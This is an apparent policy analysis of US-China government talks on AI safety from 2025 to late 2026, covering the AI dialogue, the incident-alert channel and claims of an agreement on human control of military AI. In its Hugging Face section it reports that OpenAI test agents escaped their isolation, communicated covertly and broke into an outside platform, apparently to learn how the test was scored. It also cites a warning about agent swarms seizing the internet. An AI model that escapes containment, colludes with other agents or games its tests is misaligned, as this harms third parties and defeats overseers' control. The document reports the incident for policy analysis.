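The main argument for resuming was that the two countries face some of the same dangers. A terrorist could use an American or a Chinese model to help make a biological weapon, and the disease could spread to both countries. Singer, of the Carnegie Endowment, argues that neither government can prevent such misuse alone. He thinks the two governments should begin by comparing how they test models for extreme risks, because both countries' tests are immature and poorly standardised. One useful subject would be "red teaming", in which testers deliberately try to make a model misbehave.

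Singer also answers the complaint that China does not take such risks seriously. The Shanghai AI Lab, a Chinese research institute, has since developed its own tests for extreme risks, and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark said its results resembled his company's. This is better evidence than official statements because it shows Chinese researchers spending time and money on the problem, but it does not show that the people who would negotiate with Bessent shared their concern.

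MacCarthy and Schonander want modest talks in which technical officials from each side meet regularly and explain how they identify and reduce particular risks, such as help with cyberattacks. Neither side would have to change anything in return for a change by the other. They compare this with the 2024 statement on nuclear weapons, in which, in their view, each president affirmed something his government already wanted to do. The plan needs little trust because it contains no promises to break. But it can only spread good practice between governments that already want it, and it could not stop a company or an army determined to do something dangerous.

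Chow reported that Jeannette Chu, who handled export controls at the US embassy in Beijing from 2005 to 2010, said talking is "how we get visibility" into where China is going with AI. Chu also spoke of understanding Chinese vulnerabilities in order to exploit them. Such remarks give some support to the Chinese scholars who fear espionage. China would also learn about American work in the meetings, so Singer would keep certain things out of the conversation, such as the prompts that make models reveal sensitive data and specialist biological knowledge.

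### The case against, and the replies

Chris McGuire, who led policy on AI and China at the NSC under Biden, makes the most developed sceptical argument. He argues in *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China* that the Chinese government cares more about falling behind the United States than about terrorists with dangerous models, and that it sees safety talks as a way to get technology it needs to catch up. He cites the Geneva meeting as evidence. He expects China to resist any limit on its AI and to break any it accepted, and he thinks nobody could verify compliance.

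Past dealings with China partly support his view. In 2015, Xi and President Barack Obama agreed that neither government would hack to steal trade secrets for commercial gain. Kimmel calls that agreement short-lived and unenforceable, because it depended on proving a hacker's intent. American officials also came to believe that talks on cybersecurity and on China's entry into the World Trade Organization had put American companies at a disadvantage. Richard Blumenthal, a Democratic senator, told Semafor he feared the AI talks would lead to theft of intellectual property. Senators Andy Kim, a Democrat, and James Lankford, a Republican, were open to talking.

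McGuire would allow talks that dealt only with safety if the United States tightened export controls at the same time. He estimates that closing the gaps in the controls could extend the American lead from eight months to eighteen or twenty-four. China would then, he argues, be afraid enough of American AI to accept limits on its own systems in exchange for limits on American ones. He notes that the United States and the Soviet Union agreed on their first hotline and a partial ban on nuclear tests only after the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962 had frightened them both. Chinese leaders have had no such experience, and McGuire does not want to wait for one.

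China's response to Mythos fits part of this theory, since a model that Chinese institutions could not use seems to have made their government more willing to talk. But with nuclear weapons, which Kimmel considers the closer parallel to AI, China has responded to being behind by building more warheads instead of negotiating. If he is right, a wider gap in AI would make China work harder to catch up.

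MacCarthy and Schonander reply that McGuire judges the talks by the wrong standard. He asks whether China would accept and obey limits, but they are proposing an exchange of information that imposes none. They agree with him that chip controls should stay out of the talks. McGuire could answer that China would raise the controls anyway, as it did in Geneva, and that a polite exchange would not prevent the disasters that justify the talks. Both sides would accept a narrow meeting about safety, though they disagree more about what it could achieve.

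To find out which subjects such a meeting might make progress on, Kimmel asked seven former American officials who had negotiated with China and six people involved in unofficial talks on AI safety to score twelve possible topics. They rated each from 1 to 5 for value and for the chance of progress. Both groups thought cooperation valuable. The former officials gave only two topics a better than even chance of progress, nuclear risk and using new AI models to repair flaws in open-source software. The people from the unofficial talks were more hopeful about nearly every topic. Thirteen people, mostly from Kimmel's own contacts, are too few to prove much, but the difference makes sense because the former officials had watched more agreements with China fail.

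Both countries depend on the same open-source programs, so repairing them looks like an obvious response to Mythos. But the best tool for finding and fixing flaws was an American model that the US government reserved for approved American users. Triolo called giving Chinese institutions access to such models "politically radioactive". The two governments could still exchange lists of flaws, though each would have to trust the other to repair the flaws before its hackers used them.

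The Trump administration did not adopt McGuire's combination of talks and maximum pressure that summer. To avoid raising tensions, it had held off putting DeepSeek, the memory-chip maker CXMT and more than 100 other Chinese companies on a trade blacklist, although American officials had flagged them as security risks.

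## September 2026: a new dialogue and a channel for AI incidents

Chinese and American trade officials met in New York on Sunday 20 September 2026, four days before Trump and Xi were due to hold talks at the White House. It was the eighth round of the trade consultations and the first to include a dialogue on AI, according to a Chinese commerce ministry spokesperson quoted by Global Times. At the meeting, Bessent proposed a channel for the two governments to warn each other about AI incidents. By the end of the week, both governments had announced that they would set one up.

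### The session in New York

The delegations met at the headquarters of JPMorgan Chase. According to Caixin's *Bessent Says US Proposed a China-US AI Safety Notification Mechanism* (2026, in Chinese), they arrived at about 10:30 a.m. and the Chinese officials left shortly before 8 p.m. The day was longer than the seven hours in Geneva, but the officials also had to deal with tariffs, a new Board of Trade and the extension of the trade truce. Neither side's account shows how much time they spent on AI.

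Bessent and Greer led for the United States. He Lifeng led for China, accompanied by Li Chenggang, China's chief trade negotiator, and Liao Min, the vice finance minister, who had been involved since the spring. All of them had negotiated on trade before, but none works mainly on AI, so the old complaint that China had sent diplomats instead of experts could now apply to the heads of both delegations. Press accounts of the New York session mention none of the regulators or technology specialists who had gone to Geneva, but Caixin names only the most senior Chinese members, so technical staff may have attended.

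Almost everything known about the AI discussion comes from the Americans. Bessent told reporters that the United States had proposed a "notification mechanism" for AI incidents that could affect national security, according to the Associated Press's *Bessent: US proposes AI incident alert system in talks with China* (2026). He wanted "a shared vision of common goals and common threats", and said it was very important for the world's two leading AI powers to be more open with each other. He also said the two sides had agreed to meet again, but The Korea Times' *Bessent says US, China had successful meeting with focus on trade, AI* (2026) notes that he gave no further details.

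The Chinese account, published by China Daily, has one sentence on AI: "They also held dialogues on AI-related issues." He Lifeng and Li left without speaking to reporters, according to *What's the US–China AI 'hotline' that Trump plans to pitch to Xi* (2026), an Al Jazeera explainer reprinted by Dominican Republic Post. As of that Sunday evening, China had neither publicly accepted nor publicly rejected the American proposal for an emergency line.

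Greer added that export controls on advanced AI chips and chipmaking machines were not on the agenda for the AI discussion, Caixin reported. American officials had taken the same position before Geneva, but the Chinese raised the controls there anyway. Greer's remark does not rule out that they did so again in New York, perhaps during the trade talks that day.

Kratsios gave a similar account of American aims on Fox News that Sunday, saying that the "key thing" Washington wanted to discuss was "avoiding shared risks". He was now publicly defending safety talks, though he had been one of the administration's strongest critics of them and had complained a year earlier that nobody working on AI safety could define it.

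Caixin reported that the proposal would go to the summit for consideration, and Lawrence and Nitzberg (2026), in *Trump to decide whether to green light US-China artificial intelligence 'hotline' agreement*, cited sources who said the decision was Trump's. Some outside experts were already welcoming the proposal. George Chen of the consultancy The Asia Group told the Associated Press that the mechanism set a precedent other countries might follow. Singer, of the Carnegie Endowment, called sharing information about threats "an obvious win for both sides".

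### Xi's visit and Trump's reluctance about guardrails

Xi visited the United States from 23 to 25 September and met Trump at the White House on the morning of the 24th. Sputnik's *White House: Chinese and US Leaders Agree to Use the Term "Super Intelligence"* (2026, in Chinese) summarizes Xi's remarks on AI. He called both countries major AI powers that could compete but had even more reason to cooperate, and said each should use its strengths instead of guarding against the other. He proposed that they continue their AI dialogue, discuss risks and benefits, and jointly prevent the misuse of AI. He also wanted humans to keep control of the technology.

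Xi went further than he had at Busan, where he listed AI with telecom fraud and infectious diseases as a field for cooperation. Misuse had been Bessent's main concern since the spring, and Xi now adopted preventing it as a shared aim. His remark about countries guarding against each other was probably a complaint about export controls, though milder than what he had told Biden.

In the same summary, Trump replies that AI concerns the future of humanity and that the two countries should keep talking and cooperate more. This was warmer than most of what he said about AI at home. The Associated Press reported that weekend that he had resisted calls to slow AI development because doing so would help China catch up. *China, US to open AI ‘comm channel’* (2026) notes that he had "repeatedly dismissed fears that AI could pose a threat to humanity". In May he had told Fox News that it was hard to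 add guardrails while competing, and he had since given no sign of changing his mind.

Pressure for guardrails was growing within the American AI industry. Earlier in September, Amodei had proposed pacing the development of the most advanced models to give governments and researchers more time to manage the risks, but Trump did not accept the proposal. In his essay, quoted in the Al Jazeera explainer, Amodei warned that within six to twelve months a swarm of AI agents might be able to take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

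An emergency line was easier for the president to accept because it restricts no one. American companies can still train any model they like, as fast as they like. This probably explains why he approved one of the few safety measures on offer despite disliking guardrails. The lack of restrictions also limits what the line can do, since a warning about an incident comes only after something has gone wrong.

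The two leaders do not seem to have announced anything about AI while they were together. On the Friday evening, Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) still wrote in *Before the first AI crisis* that the summit had ended "without a formal AI agreement". The White House published its fact sheet at about 11:30 that night. The Chinese announcement followed about six hours later, if Xinhua's time stamps are in Beijing time.

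### The two texts compared

The American text is one paragraph of the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026). *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) reproduces that paragraph next to the Chinese text. Xinhua published the Chinese list of eight results, in which AI is seventh, after cooperation against drugs and before the loan of two giant pandas to Zoo Atlanta.

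| Point | White House fact sheet | Chinese list |
|---|---|---|
| Status of the dialogue | The two countries "established" it | The two sides "agree on the establishment" of it |
| Name | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" |
| Purpose | To exchange views on "risks and benefits related to SI" | To exchange views on "risks and benefits related to AI" |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
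| Incidents | The two countries agreed to establish a "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents" | The same, "for AI incidents" |
| Terminology | The leaders agreed to say "super intelligence" | No mention |

The two paragraphs are so alike that officials must have drafted them together, which was new. After Woodside and Geneva, each government described the talks in its own terms, and after Beijing in May, only China announced them.

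The shared statement of purpose is the most significant change. In 2023 the American readout presented the talks as being about risk and safety, while the Chinese one did not mention risk. Both governments have now accepted "benefits", the Chinese term, and "risks", the American one. Chinese officials can use "benefits" to raise access to technology, which for them includes chips, and American officials can use "risks" to raise misuse and loss of control. Greer said chips were off the agenda, but nothing in either text prevents Chinese officials from raising them.

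"By" November and "in" November differ slightly in meaning, though the difference looks like loose drafting. Read strictly, the American text allows a meeting in October and sets November as the limit. Sputnik's Chinese summary renders it as "before November". The Chinese text allows only November, when the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen would bring the two presidents together again. A meeting around that summit would satisfy the Chinese wording exactly and the American wording on any relaxed reading, so neither government had much reason to argue about the difference.

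There is a real but minor disagreement over the name. Trump had coined "super intelligence" after complaining on social media about the term "AI". CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) attributes to the White House the claim that both leaders had agreed on the new term. Stan's *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (2026) presents the claim as fact. The best evidence against the claim is that Chinese officials kept saying "AI", in their list and again at Guo Jiakun's foreign ministry briefing on the 28th.

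Perhaps Xi politely raised no objection and the Americans took this for consent. In practice, the two names cause no difficulty as long as everyone involved knows they refer to the same technology. But an official who took the American text literally could conclude that an "SI incident" had to involve a system that surpasses humans, which would exclude an accident with an ordinary chatbot or software agent. The eventual rules for the channel will need a definition that doesn't depend on either name.

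Neither AI paragraph specifies who will lead the dialogue, how often it will meet or which agencies will take part. Neither mentions criminals or terrorists, although Bessent had justified the talks by the need to keep powerful models away from them. Both also omit nuclear weapons, military AI and the principle of human control, which Xi had raised on the Thursday.

After the eight results, the Chinese list includes a separate note that the two armed forces will conclude a memorandum on crisis communication and prevention "as soon as possible". This placement suggests that the Chinese government regards military communication and the AI channel as separate matters. The two will be hard to keep separate if an AI system on a drone or warship causes an incident.

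### A new dialogue, with New York as its first session

A second round of the Geneva talks had been promised since August 2024 but not held, and the events of September 2026 could naturally be seen as that round. Some Chinese statements support this. Xi spoke of *continuing* the AI dialogue. Guo, according to Xinhua, said that China was willing to keep in touch through "inter-governmental dialogue on AI", the term Chinese officials had used for the Geneva talks.

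The texts themselves suggest that this was a new dialogue rather than a resumption of the Geneva talks. Both governments used the word "establish", which implies that the dialogue did not already exist. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026), the urgent bulletin that broke the news in China, doesn't mention Geneva or the agreement between Biden and Xi. The commerce ministry called the New York session the first dialogue on AI under the trade consultations. That wording allows for an earlier dialogue elsewhere, but the ministry would have had good reason to mention the Geneva talks if it thought it was resuming them. In November, Bessent also spoke of a "new dialogue", according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026).

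Responsibility had also passed from diplomats and security officials to trade negotiators, and none of the three officials who led the Geneva delegations appears in accounts of the New York session. It is therefore more accurate to call this a new dialogue. Xi's "continue" also fits that reading, since he spoke four days after the New York session and could have been referring to it.

Both texts call the November meeting the "next exchange", and the Xinhua bulletin calls it the "next round". Each phrase implies an earlier round, which can only be the New York meeting. So the 2026 dialogue held its first session five days before the governments announced it. The November meeting would be the second session, whereas the Geneva talks never had a second round.

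No published text shows that the trade negotiators took over the comparison of definitions begun in Geneva. However, they do not inherit the old quarrels about who had misled whom over the agenda. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reports that the leaders extended the trade truce by only two months, which is an advantage because the trade teams would have to meet again soon in any case.

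It is less clear who is in charge on the Chinese side. He Lifeng led the New York talks, and the commerce ministry said it would follow them up under the trade consultations. But the Chinese list puts the AI dialogue in a separate item from the trade consultations and their results, and the foreign ministry answered questions about the dialogue on the 28th. Guo described it as part of a "constructive China-U.S. relationship of strategic stability", the phrase that heads the Chinese list. The foreign ministry evidently sees the talks, as it did in 2024, as part of managing the whole relationship. If the two ministries disagree about the dialogue's purpose, American officials may prepare for a different kind of meeting from the one they get, as they did in Geneva.

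Wang Zichen, of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, was more hopeful. He told ABC News that the emphasis on contacts between working officials and on crisis management showed an effort to make stability "more durable and institutionalized". That reasonably describes the summit as a whole, which also set the Board of Trade to work, but on AI the governments had so far agreed only on a name each, a month and an intention.

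### What the incident channel consists of

The proposal became vaguer between Sunday and Friday. In New York, Bessent had described a notification mechanism for incidents that could affect national security. Both published texts refer instead to a communication channel for incidents. Under a notification mechanism, a government would normally be expected to tell the other when something happens, whereas a communication channel only gives it the means to do so. Omitting "national security" also removes the only limit on which incidents would qualify. No official has explained these changes. Chinese negotiators may have resisted an obligation to report accidents, or both sides may have chosen words they could agree on within five days.

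Berkowitz noted at the time that it was unclear which incidents would justify using the channel, or what each side would tell the other. The table shows what the September texts and the American officials' remarks settle and what they leave out.

| Question | Public in September 2026 | Not public |
|---|---|---|
| Who may send a warning? | Either government | Which office sends it, and whether a company can ask for one |
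| About what? | AI "incidents"; Bessent had proposed those that could affect national security | Any definition, any minimum level of harm, and whether military systems count |
| To whom? | The other government | Which office receives it, in what language, and whether anyone is on duty at night |
| In what form? | A "communication channel" | Whether this means a telephone, a written message or a list of contacts |
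| What follows? | Nothing | Whether the receiver must confirm, answer by a deadline, share evidence or keep the matter secret |

The two governments announced only an agreement to establish a channel, and the simplest explanation for most of the missing details is that officials had not yet settled them. Keeping some details secret would also be sensible. Governments do not usually publish their duty officers' telephone numbers, and an attacker could use a public list of reportable incidents to stay below the reporting threshold.

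They may also have had different uses in mind. One government might want to admit an accident so that the other does not mistake it for an attack. Xiao, the Tsinghua researcher, had warned of this mistake. A government under attack might want to ask whether the other was responsible. Or one might want to warn the other that criminals were using an AI model against both countries, the case that worried Bessent.

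These uses require different people and different degrees of trust. A warning about criminals embarrasses no one, and bank regulators or police could pass it on. A government that admits an accident has to reveal that one of its leading companies has lost control of a system, and its rival could exploit or publish that information. Asking about an attack is the most delicate use, because both governments hack each other and would deny it. If the channel develops at all, it will probably begin with warnings about criminals. Preventing the confusion that Xiao fears would require the other uses too.

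The choice of office matters for the same reason. The Treasury negotiated the channel, but it does not defend American computer networks or test AI models. On the weekend of the New York talks, Trump said that he would create an "AI Force" with a new "AI czar", according to a headline in the Al Jazeera explainer, but neither September text gives this office a role in the channel. On the Chinese side, He Lifeng's staff would have to pass a message on to the internet regulator, the police or the army before anybody could act on it.

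### The Hugging Face break-in as a worked example

An incident in July 2026 shows how much these details matter. OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of its AI agents, which are models that can carry out long computer tasks on their own. During the test, agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers worldwide share AI models. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by the independent AI evaluator METR, found that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI believed it had isolated from each other had been communicating on an unauthorised message board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. METR concluded that they seemed to be mainly trying to find out how the test was scored.

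The two governments had no AI channel at the time. Suppose that they had already opened the one they agreed on in September.

A company would have to give the first warning, because OpenAI and Hugging Face would know about the break-in before any government did. An agreement between Washington and Beijing does not oblige either company to report it. If the company waits until it understands what happened, the governments will have nothing to send through the channel during the hours when a warning would be most useful.

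Suppose next that OpenAI calls the US government at once. An official then has to decide whether this is an "incident". There are good arguments that it is. Chinese developers publish their models on Hugging Face and Chinese companies download from it, so an intruder who altered files there could do damage in China. Chinese security teams might also notice an attack coming from American computers and suspect American intelligence. But the victim was an American company, the attackers belonged to another, and no Chinese government system was involved, so the official could just as reasonably call it a domestic crime or a failed experiment.

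The process would most likely stall at this point. An official who sends the warning tells a rival that a leading American laboratory has lost control of hundreds of agents, and reveals something about how it tests them. The official also takes the blame if the news leaks or upsets a trade negotiation that week. Because no rule requires a warning, caution and self-interest both favour silence. An agreed threshold would make sending the warning routine, and an official who failed to send it would have to explain why.

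If the official decides to warn China, the message has to be useful. In July the official could have told China that software agents had escaped from a test, that no one had ordered the attack, and when it began, but not why the agents had done it, since METR published its findings only in August. The Chinese recipient would then have to judge whether to believe an American claim that an attack by American software was an accident. Intelligence officers are trained to distrust that kind of claim. Technical details, such as the addresses the agents operated from, would help, but they might also help Chinese hackers.

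A recipient who believed the message could ask Chinese companies to check their recently downloaded files, and could tell the army not to treat the traffic as hostile. Neither September text requires a reply, so the American sender might never learn whether anyone had acted on the message.

The case for using the channel would have been much stronger if the agents had broken into a Chinese platform. China would have seen an attack on its territory from American computers, and American officials would have urgently wanted to explain it. They would also want to hear from Beijing if a Chinese laboratory's agents got into an American bank. A threshold could start from such cases, for example by covering any AI system that its developer no longer controls and that has entered computers in the other country. Under that rule, the July break-in would have qualified only if it had affected Chinese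 systems, and investigators often can't establish that in the first days.

A lower threshold also has a drawback. CBS News had already reported on six more incidents of unexpected or concerning AI behaviour at OpenAI, and other companies have had their own. If each government reported every such incident, the office receiving the reports would soon stop reading them carefully. The two countries would need a rule that covers perhaps a few cases a year, and they would have to agree on it without having compared in detail what each considers dangerous.

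### Lessons from older hotlines

Journalists quickly likened the channel to the "red telephone" between Washington and Moscow, which was actually a teleprinter link. The United States and the Soviet Union signed a memorandum setting it up in June 1963, after messages between their leaders had taken many hours to arrive during the Cuban Missile Crisis. They chose text because a written message is easier to translate accurately and gives the reader time to think. The memorandum specified the equipment and the cable route, and operators at each end sent test messages around the clock. During the Arab–Israeli war of 1967, President Lyndon Johnson and the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, used the link to explain what their fleets were doing in the Mediterranean.

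The 1963 memorandum left the two heads of government to decide which events justified a message, and the link worked. This is weak support for delaying a threshold in the September agreement, because the crises that concerned those leaders were few and obvious. AI incidents are far more common and usually begin inside private companies, so somebody well below the president will have to choose which of them to report.

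The two superpowers did eventually agree on a rule for accidents. In an agreement signed in September 1971, each promised to notify the other immediately of any accidental, unauthorised or unexplained incident involving a possible nuclear detonation that could create a risk of nuclear war. They also promised to report unidentified objects detected by their missile warning systems, and signs of interference with those systems, if these could create the same risk. This agreement is much closer than the red telephone to what Bessent proposed in New York. It came eight years after the first link and concerned weapons that the two governments owned and could count.

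China and the United States have had a less encouraging experience with their own emergency lines. The Al Jazeera explainer recounts that Presidents Bill Clinton and Jiang Zemin agreed in 1997 to create a secure telephone link, and a military hotline followed in 2008. The military line allows each side 48 hours to respond, and US officials have complained that sometimes nobody picks up. In February 2023, after the United States shot down the Chinese balloon, Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin asked for a call with his counterpart, but China declined.

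Communication failed in 2023 because Chinese officials regarded a conversation as something the United States had to earn, not because of faulty equipment. Their defence ministry said the shooting had not created the right atmosphere for one. American officials tend to value hotlines most when relations are at their worst, but the Chinese government has often cut contacts at those times to show displeasure. An AI incident serious enough to require the channel would probably also anger China, especially if the software was American.

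A 48-hour delay could be more harmful in an AI incident than in a dispute about a balloon, because hundreds of agents working at machine speed could attack many systems in that time. Placing the channel with the trade teams may help, because they have kept talking through several disputes since 2025 and both presidents want the talks to continue. But trade negotiators are used to planning their meetings weeks ahead, and they have not yet had to respond to an urgent call about software.

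Kelly and colleagues, writing for the Institute for Security and Technology, think the Chinese and American governments need a habit of talking before the first AI crisis. Soviet and American operators developed that habit by exchanging messages when nothing was wrong. The Chinese and American governments could do the same with a monthly test and an invented incident. They wouldn't first have to agree on chips, guardrails or what to call the technology.

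## The Shenzhen meeting and its aftermath, November and December 2026

Another exchange on AI was due by the end of November under the September announcements. The obvious occasion was the summit of Asia-Pacific leaders that China was hosting in Shenzhen on 18 and 19 November, where Trump and Xi would meet for the third time that year. On 10 November, Bessent and Secretary of State Marco Rubio both spoke publicly about the talks. Bessent expected the two governments to do much more than Rubio said they had done so far.

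### What the governments expected

Bessent told a gala of the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York that the Shenzhen meeting would advance the new dialogue, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He said the dialogue was meant to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". He expected the two sides to exchange "best practices" for testing advanced models before their release and for keeping "human judgment firmly in command". They had also agreed to set up a direct line for serious incidents.

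Neither government had previously given such a detailed agenda for the 2026 dialogue; the September texts mention only "risks and benefits" and the incident channel. Testing looks like the most practical item, because each government can explain how it checks whether a model could help a hacker without handing over the model or promising to stop anyone from releasing it. This still carries some risk, since a rival could use a good description of a test to work out what the testers would miss. Kyle Chan, a fellow at Brookings, thought cooperation might start with sharing limited, non-sensitive technical information but warned that distrust could hold it back, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

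Bessent was also more specific about the incident channel. According to the summary of his prepared text in Newsroom America's *Bessent Says US Wants to 'De-Risk, Not Decouple' From China* (2026), either country would be able to alert the other promptly to serious incidents involving its models. The natural reading is that each country would report on its own models, which goes beyond sharing tips about criminals, the danger Bessent had stressed since May. The September texts do not specify whose models count, and no Chinese official is known to have described the channel as Bessent did.

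Rubio was asked the same day whether the two governments had held serious discussions on AI guardrails since the September summit. He said there had been conversations "at a technical level", but "we don't have anything to announce on it", according to IANS's *US-China AI talks still unfinished, says Rubio* (2026). He said each side had heard the other's perspective and the matter was "still a work in progress". He thought the leaders should raise it at the summit.

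Rubio's answer was the first public sign since September that technical staff were talking. When he said "I know there's been conversations with them," he also seemed to be describing another department's work, which fits the Treasury's lead role. He did not contradict Bessent, who had spoken almost entirely about the future. But his answer means that nine days before the presidents met, their officials had no agreed text on AI that he was ready to announce.

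Chinese officials disclosed less. Ambassador Xie Feng spoke at the same gala as Bessent and said both countries "stand to gain from cooperation and lose from confrontation". The Associated Press report, Sedensky's *Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent calls for more balanced US-China trade ties* (2026), includes no quotes from him on AI. A week later, EconoTimes noted that China's public summary did not list model testing or human authority over decisions among the dialogue's subjects.

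On 16 November, the day the United States tightened its chip restrictions again, a reporter asked Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning whether an AI declaration that the United States had reportedly signed with nine other countries would affect the coming summit. Mao answered that nobody should draw ideological lines in AI or form "closed and exclusive small circles", according to Yicai's *Foreign ministry: all parties should work together on AI development and governance* (2026, in Chinese). She said China and the United States were in contact about the leaders' meeting, and she did not link the AI talks or the summit to her complaint.

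### The meeting of 19 November

Ng reported that Trump and Xi talked for about an hour. They also had to cover tariffs, farm purchases, Iran, drugs, illegal migration, online fraud and Taiwan, so AI can hardly have taken more than a few minutes.

According to the Chinese readout, published by Xinhua, Xi said the two countries should strengthen communication and coordination "to guard against security risks" of AI and ensure that it "always remains under human control". He had already called for human control at the White House in September, and The Business Times' *'Under human control'* (2026) took its headline from the phrase. In September he had also wanted to discuss AI's benefits, but in Shenzhen he mentioned only its dangers, the focus American officials had wanted since 2023.

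Xi's sentence is a proposal, however. The readout uses the word "agreed" only once, to report that the two sides will "map out an action plan" for what Chinese officials call a constructive relationship of strategic stability. It doesn't say what the plan will contain or when it is due. No public statement links the plan to AI, but the plan may well cover it, because Xinhua had quoted Guo Jiakun in September calling the AI dialogue "integral" to that kind of relationship. If it does, the two governments would have to write down what the dialogue is for, which they have so far avoided.

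The readout also reports Trump's call for more cooperation in "farm products, energy and super intelligence". The Chinese drafters used his term when reporting his words and "artificial intelligence" when reporting Xi's. This is a sensible way to handle the disagreement over the name, since China neither adopts the American term nor objects to it. The United States sells farm products and fuel to China, so Trump may have been thinking of AI partly as business, whereas Xi had just mentioned it as a security risk.

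Trump told the assembled Asia-Pacific leaders the same day that the United States opposed any global regulation that could control or stifle AI. He accepted that the technology had harmful elements that needed careful management, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). The summary of Euronews' *US President Trump rejects global AI regulation* (2026) describes the two leaders' approaches as "contrasting". They disagree about worldwide rules, as Xi had called in July for shared rules and technical standards. The disagreement does less harm to the bilateral dialogue, which makes no rules, because a president can oppose international regulation of American companies and still want to be able to talk to Beijing.

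### The "minimum guardrails"

Trump sounded more open to AI guardrails in November than he had in September. On the morning of the September summit, he wrote that AI would be a big topic, "but I want to leave it exactly where it is", according to the Associated Press report in Naharnet's *Trump says China, US both opposed to AI guardrails* (2026). He added, "Our guardrail is the DOJ!", meaning the US Department of Justice. After meeting Xi in Shenzhen, he told NBC that "we think it's good to have at least minimum guardrails", according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026).

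That article's headline overstates the remark by presenting it as an agreement between the two leaders. Trump said that they shared a strong interest in the subject but "didn't get into the definition", so by his own account they had not discussed what a minimum guardrail would be. He could have meant tests before release, the incident channel or limits on weapons, or he could have had nothing specific in mind.

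The exact words are doubtful too. BigGo Finance quotes Trump telling Xi that China has "limitless demand" for farm goods, while Ng, reporting the same remarks, has "insatiable appetite". BigGo Finance also converts dollar sums into yen. It seems to have translated Trump's words back into English from a Japanese report, and may have done the same with the wording on guardrails. The Chinese readout does not mention guardrails.

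The White House published fact sheets on the Beijing and Washington meetings, but none is known for Shenzhen. On 19 November it did publish a notice, *ICYMI* (2026), whose title lists "Super Intelligence" among the subjects of a Fox News television interview with Trump. He had given the interview from Shenzhen "last night", which was the evening of the 18th in American time and probably the morning of the 19th in Chinese time. He may therefore have given it before he met Xi, in which case it can't show what they agreed.

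### Bessent's account of an agreement on military AI

The most important result claimed for the Shenzhen meeting came a day later, when Bessent, back in the United States, told CNBC it was very important that Trump and Xi had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". He added that AI should not be "autonomous for major military actions". Later in the interview, he said both sides agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". According to the Reuters report carried by AsiaOne, he counted this among the main achievements of Trump's trip to Asia.

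These statements differ from each other, and they differ from what the two governments had said before.

| Statement | What it covers | What it asks of people | Who has published it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lima, November 2024 | The decision to use nuclear weapons | To keep control | Both governments |
| Xi in Shenzhen | AI in general | To keep control | China |
| Bessent, first version | Any military decision that AI makes | To be involved | Bessent, on television |
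| Bessent, second version | The launch of a major military operation | To be involved | Bessent, on television |

The first version can hardly be meant literally. Some warships carry guns that detect and shoot at incoming missiles automatically, because a sailor would react too slowly. A rule about "any" military decision would forbid this automatic mode, and neither navy seems likely to accept that. "Major" is therefore the more realistic word, but it needs a definition. Sinking a ship would presumably count as major. Shooting down an unmanned aircraft or disabling a satellite could start a war, but might or might not count.

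An admiral might order a hundred drones into the Taiwan Strait to attack enemy vessels, which the drones would then find and choose on their own. This would satisfy Bessent's second version, since a human ordered the operation, but break the first, since software made each decision to fire. Negotiators who wanted a rule their armed forces could follow would have to settle whether a person must approve the operation, the target or the shot.

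Bessent's version would apply to much more of a likely war than the Lima statement, because it includes conventional weapons. But its requirement for human involvement is weaker than the Lima statement's "control", which suggests that someone can understand what the system is about to do and stop it. A person with three seconds to approve a list of targets is "involved" but may have very little control. AsiaOne also reports that the agreement requires "other safeguards", without naming any.

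### Whether China agreed to it

China is not known to have confirmed Bessent's account. The Chinese readout does not mention the armed forces in connection with AI, and EconoTimes notes that the foreign ministry's account describes no specific safety mechanism agreed by the leaders. The omission of military AI is slightly more significant than usual because the ministry's first account of the Lima meeting also left it out, but a spokesperson added it a few hours later. No such addition has appeared for Shenzhen.

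Bessent's claim is still believable. He travelled to Shenzhen with Trump and leads the dialogue on the American side. Xi did talk about human control, and China had already accepted the principle for nuclear weapons and endorsed "prudent and responsible" development of military AI, so Xi would have had no obvious reason to object if Trump remarked that a machine should not start a war.

It is less clear whether the two men made a commitment. Biden's and Xi's advisers had taken about a year to negotiate the ten words on nuclear weapons in the Lima statement, and those words covered a narrower subject on which the United States already had a published policy. Nine days before the November 2026 meeting, Rubio had nothing to announce. Officials might have drafted a wider promise covering conventional war in those nine days, but they would probably then have published it, as they did with the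 AI paragraphs in September. Trump's comment that the leaders had not gone into definitions also makes a negotiated text less likely.

Another reason for caution is that Bessent may have mistaken polite silence for agreement. This administration has overstated Chinese agreement before, as it apparently did in September over the term "super intelligence". Naharnet reported that Trump's post about the Department of Justice claimed that leaving AI alone was "China's position also". A few hours later, Xi asked for safeguards at the White House.

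Most likely, Xi repeated his general point about human control, Trump agreed, one of them applied it to war, and Bessent later described the exchange as an agreement. That would explain the loose wording, the lack of a document and China's silence. It would also mean that neither army has received new instructions. By 28 November, neither side had explained how the understanding would work (Udinmwen, 2026, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*).

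It is also unclear who would do the explaining. Bessent runs a finance ministry, and no defence official from either country is known to have spoken about the agreement. He said that competition over AI would not affect the agreement, since "there's nothing to do with competition" in keeping a human involved. But in the same interview he called Chinese models "dangerous", said that attackers were using them, and described the American lead in AI as the best defence. In May he had spoken of Chinese officials as partners against criminals, so his public trust in them does not seem to have grown with the dialogue.

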